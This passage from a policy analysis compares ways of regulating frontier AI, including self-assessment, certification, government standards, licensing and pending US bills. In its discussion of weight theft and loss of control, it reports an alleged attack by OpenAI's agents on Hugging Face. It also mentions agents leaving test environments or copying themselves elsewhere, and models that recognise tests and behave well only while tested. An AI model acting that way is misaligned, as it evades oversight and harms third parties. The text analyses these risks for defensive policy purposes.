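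The Commission has been more effective when it has investigated for itself. In April 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching an app that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. Within four months, TikTok had agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently, and the Commission made this binding. In July 2025, the Commission provisionally found that the shopping site Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of information about its own marketplace. The Commission's mystery shoppers had found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products on the site. In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how features such as infinite scrolling could harm its users.

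The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account verification, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned the quality of a risk assessment, and an investigator can establish all of them without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The Temu case is the most useful for AI. The Commission could check the company's assessment by buying products, so it didn't need to find flaws in the company's reasoning. A regulator could similarly check a developer's claim about its biology filters by paying people to try to get past them.

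### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002, is the American law closest to certification in exchange for reduced liability. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared that one failed bomb detector could bring ruinous lawsuits. The law lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for protection.

*Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) describes two main levels of protection that the department can give a product. If a product is "designated", its seller's liability is capped at an agreed amount of insurance. Victims can't claim punitive damages, and they can sue only the seller, not the airport or stadium that used the product. The seller of a "certified" product gets these protections plus a complete defence against product liability claims. A court must presume that the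 defence applies unless the seller obtained it through fraud or wilful misconduct in dealing with the department. Protection lasts five to eight years and can be renewed.

Under the U.S. Code (2023), federal courts hear these claims but mostly apply the law of the state where the attack happened.

For certification, the seller carries out its own safety and hazard analyses and gives them to the department, which reviews whether the product will work as intended and is safe to use. The department's criteria for both levels include how useful and effective the product is, whether it is ready for use and how much liability the seller faces. Lawyers at Venable (2018), who have handled many applications, describe the review as demanding and say that applicants must supply data. They add that companies often have to "prove a negative" by using the absence of attacks to show that their product prevents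 terrorism. An AI developer would have the same difficulty showing that its safeguards had prevented a catastrophe.

Venable believes the law has made the security industry stronger, partly because applicants have to formalise their processes. This is plausible, but Venable earns fees from applications. Attacks are so rare that nobody can compare how protected and unprotected products perform in them.

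The best-known attempt to use the law in court followed the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, when a gunman fired on a music festival from the Mandalay Bay hotel. The hotel's owner, MGM, had hired a security company with SAFETY Act certification for the festival. In July 2018, MGM asked federal courts to rule that the law protected MGM as well. The victims replied that their claims concerned MGM's own security staff, who had let the gunman bring an arsenal up to his suite. JD Supra's *In Search of Immunity* explains that, in DHS's view, the law gives protection only if an act of terrorism has occurred, and DHS hadn't declared the shooting to be one. MGM later settled with the victims for $800 million, so the courts never decided the question.

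This history shows that companies will volunteer for certification if the legal benefit is large enough. The department has approved thousands of products and services. California and Connecticut, however, offer AI developers so little legal benefit that few may join.

But the comparison with AI has an important limit. A body scanner that misses a bomb fails to prevent a danger that somebody else created, whereas a frontier model can be the source of the danger, so excusing its developer from liability removes a reason to avoid creating it. The SAFETY Act was also meant to bring to market products that companies might have withheld for fear of lawsuits, but leading AI developers are already releasing their models.

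### When self-assessment works

Self-assessment seems to work better when outsiders can measure the outcome, results arrive often, the regulator can contradict the firm, and the firm gains little by understating its risk. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of these conditions for catastrophic risks.

| | Can outsiders measure the outcome? | How often do results arrive? | Can the regulator contradict the firm? | What does the firm gain by understating risk? |
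|---|---|---|---|---|
| German banks | Yes, by counting defaults | Every year | Yes, but it took years | Lower capital requirements |
| Pollution plans | Yes, although factories report their own releases | Every year | Partly, through inspections | Very little |
| 737 MAX | Yes, but for MCAS only after a crash | Rarely | Yes, but it had delegated much of the work | Earlier sales and cheaper pilot training |
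| Digital Services Act | For some harms, such as illegal products | Every year for audits, less often for harms | Yes | Fewer costly changes to the platform |
| SAFETY Act | Hardly at all | Almost never | Yes, by refusing an application | Capped liability or a complete defence |
| Frontier AI | For minor incidents, but not for catastrophes | Often for incidents, perhaps never for catastrophes | In a few places | Earlier release, fewer safeguards and, with a certificate, less liability |

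The five cases differ in too many ways to prove which condition matters most. But the German banks show that measurable outcomes and yearly results aren't enough when understating a risk is profitable. Behn and colleagues' evidence for this is especially strong because they compare the same banks, and even the same borrowers, with and without the incentive to understate risk.

The banks' errors were still easy to find by measuring defaults. Out of 10,000 loans in the safest group, the banks' estimates implied that about six would default each year, but at the actual rate 53 would. A single year's results would expose an error that large. AI catastrophes are too rare to expose a developer's errors in the same way.

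A regulator could get more feedback by making developers predict more frequent events. Before a test, a developer could state how many of 1,000 attempts to get past its filters would succeed, or how often its agents would try to leave their test environment. Outsiders would then count how often these things happened. This would identify developers that are consistently too optimistic. But a developer that predicts minor failures well could still be wrong about disasters, just as the banks' estimates were least accurate for the rarest defaults.

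Frontier AI does best on the regulator's ability to contradict the firm's assessment. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to test models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has the skill to test them. METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's assessments, but it could do so only because Anthropic let it see them. An AI regulator would also have far fewer firms to cover than the European bank supervisors, who had to review models at 65 banks.

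Another method used by bank regulators would transfer well to AI. For a 2013 study, the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, had 32 banks assess the same hypothetical loans. Arnal and Lannoo report that the differences in assessment would have moved a capital ratio of 10 percent by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but by as much as two points for the outliers. An AI regulator could send several developers the same test results from an anonymous model and ask each to rate the risk. If one developer regularly gave lower ratings than the rest, the regulator could examine that developer's assessments first, without having to know the correct rating.

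The biggest problem with self-assessment in frontier AI is that developers gain from understating risk. A developer that rates its model as safe can release it sooner and spend less on safeguards. If certification also reduced its liability, it would gain even more from a low risk estimate. The law could limit this gain, as the output floor does in banking, by setting a minimum share of liability that every developer keeps and requiring a few safeguards for every frontier model, however low the developer's own estimate of the risk.

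## Comparison with standards set directly by government

If the law requires specific safeguards of every frontier developer, someone in government has to choose them. Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators can't do this well for most AI risks and should make companies manage the risks themselves. Twenty advocacy groups told the Senate in September 2026 that government must set the standards, because companies have shown they can't be trusted to do so. Which side has the better case depends on the hazard.

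### The case for making firms manage their own risks

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, whose maker can't predict everything people will do with it. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI varies too much for one set of rules. Developers design and train models differently, people use them for countless purposes, and each purpose brings its own dangers.
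2. AI also changes quickly, so a rule that fits today's models may not fit next year's.
3. A regulator therefore can't prescribe the right designs or safeguards in advance.
4. Performance standards don't solve the problem, because the regulator would have to specify every harm beforehand and find a way to measure it.
5. Liability applies only after somebody has suffered harm, and victims may struggle to prove who caused it.
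6. Firms know their own systems best, so the law should make them look for risks and control them, while regulators or auditors check that they do.

A restaurant that uses a model to take orders illustrates the fourth step. A regulator could easily test how often the model gets an order wrong. But if the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill a customer, and the order-taking test would not reveal that risk.

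Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may produce the required plans and then ignore them. If an AI tool has already caused trouble, they would consider stricter measures, such as requiring the regulator to approve the firm's management plan.

### How far the argument applies to frontier models

Frontier models have more varied uses than other AI, which seems to make it harder for government to set one standard for them all. But a law on catastrophic risk covers only a few kinds of harm, so the regulator can ignore uses that don't risk those harms. It also oversees few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. With so few, the regulator could set different conditions for each lab instead of writing one rule for all, as a regulator of thousands of firms has to.

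Many safeguards also have little to do with how people use a model. A rule about who may copy a model's weights works the same way whether customers use the model for poetry or chemistry.

Slow rulemaking is a bigger problem. If an agency takes two years to write a rule and developers release a major model every six months, four generations of models will appear before the rule takes effect. A rule that prescribes a training method could be obsolete by then. But a rule requiring testers to confirm that a hacking test has no route to the internet would have made sense in 2024 and would have applied directly to Anthropic's tests in 2026.

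Performance is harder to measure for some hazards than for others. A regulator can count how often testers get past a model's biology filters, but it can't count catastrophes, and it can't fully trust a test of a model's behaviour if the model may have detected the test. Coglianese and Crum add that firms can learn to score well on a test without reducing the problem it is meant to measure.

Firms know their own models best, but they don't know everything that matters. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Governments know more than developers about some threats, such as how foreign intelligence services steal secrets, and much of this knowledge is classified. *Regulating Multifunctionality* also makes the sixth step conditional on firms having the right incentives. German banks did not have them when they estimated their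 own risks.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that fixed rules aren't enough on their own. Coglianese and Crum accept this. They give the example of a chatbot asked for instructions on self-harm. The law could require it to respond with details of a crisis hotline, and its developer would still have to look for dangers that no rule covered. Their argument is therefore strong against a system made up entirely of fixed rules, but gives little reason to reject a short list of them.

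### Starting with principles and moving to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a matter of degree. A principle might require frontier AI to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. One of the paper's example rules would require developers to fine-tune models with human feedback. A developer that invented a better method would then have to keep using the old one as well.

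They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As knowledge grows, the law should probably rely more on rules. This advice depends on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
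- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of the assumptions are wrong. The first two assumptions are still mostly true of loss of control but much less true of theft, since companies and governments have protected secret files for decades. The last is reasonable for a company with a large legal department but less so for a start-up.

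The sixth assumption matters most, and it is doubtful. Replacing a rule with a principle leaves a regulator with less to write, but enforcement then requires more judgment. An inspector can enforce a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights just by reading the access logs, but enforcing a principle that security must be adequate requires knowing what adequate security is. An agency that lacks the knowledge to write the rule may also lack the knowledge to apply the principle. Schuett and colleagues partly answer this by calling for more expertise, but until the agency has it, developers would largely decide for themselves what the principle requires.

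Some bills in Congress would help government acquire that knowledge. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

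A plan to write rules later can easily stall, because developers will get used to the looser system and lobby to keep it. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to report every year on which principles it now knows enough to turn into rules, and why it has not turned the others into rules.

### The coalition's letter to the Senate

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, 17 other organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026. They asked Congress to let government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted models to be independently evaluated before developers use them internally and before release, and states to be free to pass stronger laws.

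The signatories' main reason is that companies have lost the public's trust. They argue that developers have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They add that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow best practices or even keep their own promises.

These complaints support outside checks, but not necessarily government standards, because an auditor could check a company against its own standards. The further reason for government standards is that a company shouldn't decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster is tolerable is a political choice that requires no special knowledge of AI, and elected governments make similar choices about dams and chemical plants.

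The usual reply is that agencies don't know enough to write the standards and that permanent rules won't work, as Freedman argued in the statement on Capitol Releases. This is a good objection to detailed technical rules but a much weaker one to a limit on risk, which lets developers decide how to stay below it. A limit still requires estimating the risk, so the coalition would also need some technical standards, and its letter doesn't propose any.

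To set standards, government could start with safeguards that several developers already use and make them compulsory for the rest. This would take little expertise and would stop a developer from dropping a safeguard when a rival did. But it would tie the standards to what the industry already finds affordable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* combines clear standards with independent checks that they work. It also calls for a fair, defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model that breaks clear standards or poses substantial risks to public safety.

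Government standards can also be bad for political reasons. An administration that wants fast releases could set a weak standard, and a company that met it would have a good excuse for doing no more. The coalition therefore wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

### The federal proposals

Congress has considered a direct government check on frontier models since at least 2025. That year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The autumn 2026 proposals differ mainly in when the government could stop a model.

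Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for the release of advanced models, and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That summer, OpenAI had limited the launch of a new model to a few trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 report that the administration had cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A statute could improve on this informal practice by specifying what developers have to show and giving them a way to appeal.

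Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

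The bill's liability rule is the reverse of the one in certification schemes, because the bill would increase both regulation and liability. It would apply directly to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for developers to release several more generations of models.

Evaluators inside a company can see problems that its reports leave out. Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. But evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff may start to think like them, as happened at Boeing. Rotating evaluators regularly between companies would help.

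Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought a deal was a long way off.

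A duty of care is a principle, and Coglianese and Crum point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that a binding principle too vague to measure works much like liability. A developer might therefore learn only in court whether it had complied. If the law also removed stricter state rules, it could leave the public with an unclear duty in place of clear ones.

Anthropic has lobbied for a draft bill that would let government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware), citing Politico, reports that the danger would have to come from listed causes, including bioweapons. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence.

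That condition will be hard to meet if the developer also chooses the evaluator, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. A threshold based on harm also needs a minimum probability. Almost any frontier model has some tiny chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so without a minimum, government could block almost any of them. But if the law required proof that a disaster was likely, government could rarely block a model at all.

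| Proposal | When government could stop a model | Who would test it | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release, by withholding approval | IVOs | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | When it poses a serious and immediate danger | Government evaluators inside the company | Stronger ones remain |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | When government judges it unsafe | Undecided in September | The federal law overrides them |
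| Anthropic's draft | When it risks harm above the casualty or damage threshold | Registered private evaluators | Only the Commerce Department could stop a model |

The difference between approving models and blocking them matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and the regulator can examine only 12 of the 20. Under licensing, the other eight have to wait, while under a power to block, developers release them without any government examination. Licensing is safer here, but the queue would put pressure on officials to approve models after a quick look. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that a proposed release requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with so few labs, government could perhaps assess them faster and more independently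 than a new industry of private assessors.

### The approaches side by side

| | Self-assessment with a certificate | Direct standards | Duty of care | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge government needs | Enough to judge assessments, or to supervise the certifiers | Which measures or tests work | Little to write the duty, a lot to apply it | Enough to judge each model |
| Speed of revision | Fast, because developers update their own plans | Slow, because an agency must consult and may face lawsuits | The wording can stay, but its meaning changes slowly through court cases | Fairly fast, through new licence conditions |
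| Ease of checking | Easy for promises, hard for risk estimates | Easy if the standard is specific | Hard | Hard, and under time pressure |
| Room for gaming | Large, because developers write the scenarios and thresholds | Moderate, because developers can train for the test | Large until courts clarify the duty | Moderate, because developers can use models internally without a licence |
| Equal treatment of firms | Weak, because each firm sets its own limits | Strong | Uncertain | Good only if officials publish and follow criteria |
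| Cost to small developers | High, because each needs its own risk experts | Low for simple measures, high for expensive ones | Uncertain, mostly legal fees | High, because delay can exhaust their money |
| Democratic control | Weak if the developer chooses the acceptable risk | Strong | Limited, because courts decide how much care is enough | Strong with published criteria, weak without them |

Self-assessment can cost small developers more than a simple government rule would, although opponents of regulation often assume that fixed rules hurt small companies most. If a proper self-assessment costs $10 million, it takes 0.1 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 10 percent of a $100 million one. A small developer can follow a simple rule without hiring experts to work out what to do. The rule may lose this advantage if it requires expensive protection, such as security against a foreign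 intelligence service. A regulator could lower that cost by letting small developers rent approved facilities.

Self-assessment is quicker to revise than government standards, but this is an advantage only if developers use the speed to improve safety. A developer can also quickly weaken a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Legislators could let developers strengthen protections immediately but require them to wait, say, 60 days before weakening them, so that the regulator has time to object.

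### Protecting model weights from theft

Of the three hazards, theft of weights is the best suited to a direct standard. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer has a commercial reason to prevent this, but it doesn't suffer all the harm if the thieves use the model to attack somebody else.

A regulator could require developers to have two people approve any copy of the weights, to store the decryption keys in secure hardware, and to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing.

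An inspector can check all these measures without understanding how the model works. The regulator could also test the developer's security directly by hiring a team to try to steal a dummy file the same size as the model. A successful theft would prove that the security was flawed, though a failed attempt wouldn't rule out theft by a government's best hackers.

Fixed security measures still leave gaps. A limit on connection speed does not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, and a model that serves millions of people might need a faster connection. The developer should therefore have to look for other ways the model could be stolen and explain how it has prevented them. Government would also have to decide what to do about developers that publish their models' weights, because a security rule for every frontier model would in effect forbid publication.

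### Testing for help with biological weapons

In testing for weapons risks, government and developers each know something the other needs. A developer understands how to get the best performance out of its model, while government scientists may know which steps in making a weapon are hardest. They can't publish that knowledge, so a government laboratory is a natural place to write and run secret tests. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train its model to fail the tests.

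Regulators could also set minimum standards for the developer's own tests. The hypothetical trial described earlier, with 80 volunteers, was too small to show whether the model helped. The developer would need about 225 people in each group, or 450 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 12.5 to 22.5 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. A regulator could require trials of that size without knowing much biology.

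A regulator could save money by organising a single trial for all developers. Five developers running separate trials would need about 2,250 volunteers, while a single trial with one shared comparison group would need 1,350. The results would also be easier to compare, because every model would be tested on the same task under the same conditions.

The regulator shouldn't rely on a fixed test alone. Models can improve until they all get nearly full marks, and the test then no longer distinguishes between them. New tools could also help an attacker in a way the test doesn't cover. Government could replace its secret tests every year, while developers would remain responsible for finding new scenarios and reporting surprising results immediately.

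Setting the limit is harder than designing the trial, because a model that helps amateurs with a harmless laboratory task might not help them build a weapon. Government would have to choose a cautious limit and revise it as evidence arrived, but a public limit that applied to every developer would still be better than five private ones.

### Preventing loss of control

Coglianese and Crum's argument is strongest for loss of control. Researchers don't yet know how to measure whether a model would resist human control in circumstances it has never encountered, so a regulator can't write a reliable performance standard. If the regulator required a score of 95 percent on a behaviour test, a model that recognised the test might pass easily. A developer that trained the model until it passed could make matters worse, because the model might learn to behave well only during tests.

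Regulators can still require measures that work whatever the model's intentions are. They could require developers to isolate test environments from the internet, give agents access only to the systems they need, and keep activity logs that the agents can't alter. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, takes a similar approach. Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* says the act would ensure that the largest developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

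A regulator could test a developer's shutdown mechanism with unannounced drills, timing how long the developer takes to stop every running copy of an agent. But the mechanism is useful only if somebody knows when to use it, so the law would also need to require continuous monitoring. If California's account is right, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face too late for a shutdown to help. Even a fast shutdown would not stop copies that an agent has already moved to somebody else's computers.

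Beyond these measures, the developer has to investigate its own models, because it can follow changes during training and compare a model's behavior across many settings. Outside evaluators should have enough access to challenge its conclusions. This arrangement is less satisfying than a clear standard, but one based on a bad test would give false confidence.

### Fixed minimums combined with self-assessment

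The three tasks suggest a hybrid in which government requires a short list of measures and developers assess everything else. A measure belongs on the list if it works for every frontier developer, an inspector can check it, and it will probably still make sense in several years. Schuett and colleagues offer a useful way to sort the rest, which is to ask how specific each requirement should be at most, and then who should specify it. The legislature might set the overall limit on risk, the regulator might write the security rules, and each developer might choose how to monitor its own agents.

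Developers should be able to replace a required measure with a better one, but only after convincing the regulator that the replacement is at least as safe. Each rule could also expire after three years unless the regulator renewed it. This would remove obsolete rules, but it would also give companies a regular opportunity to lobby against good ones, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons for dropping a rule.

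Someone still has to judge the parts that no rule covers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* considers giving that job to supervisors, who are government staff with the power to demand information and broad discretion over how to respond. Supervision is justified only if no other approach would work, the goal is important enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials such discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Preventing loss of control plausibly meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on whether government can hire people who understand the models. Preventing theft of model weights probably fails the first condition, because ordinary rules can address much of the risk.

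A developer that could defeat a lawsuit by proving that it had followed the list of minimum rules would also lose the incentive to do more. In Shavell's model, that incentive is what makes a modest standard safe. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly holds that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a developer's other obligations consequences. A hybrid should therefore let courts treat a broken rule as strong evidence of negligence, but also let victims argue that a developer was careless even if it followed every rule.

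Large developers may welcome a list they helped to write, particularly if it requires measures they already take and a new rival can't afford. The regulator could guard against this by publishing its evidence for each measure and asking independent experts whether a cheaper measure would work as well. A short list makes that review manageable and leaves the regulator's few experts more time for the self-assessments, where developers have the most room to mislead them.
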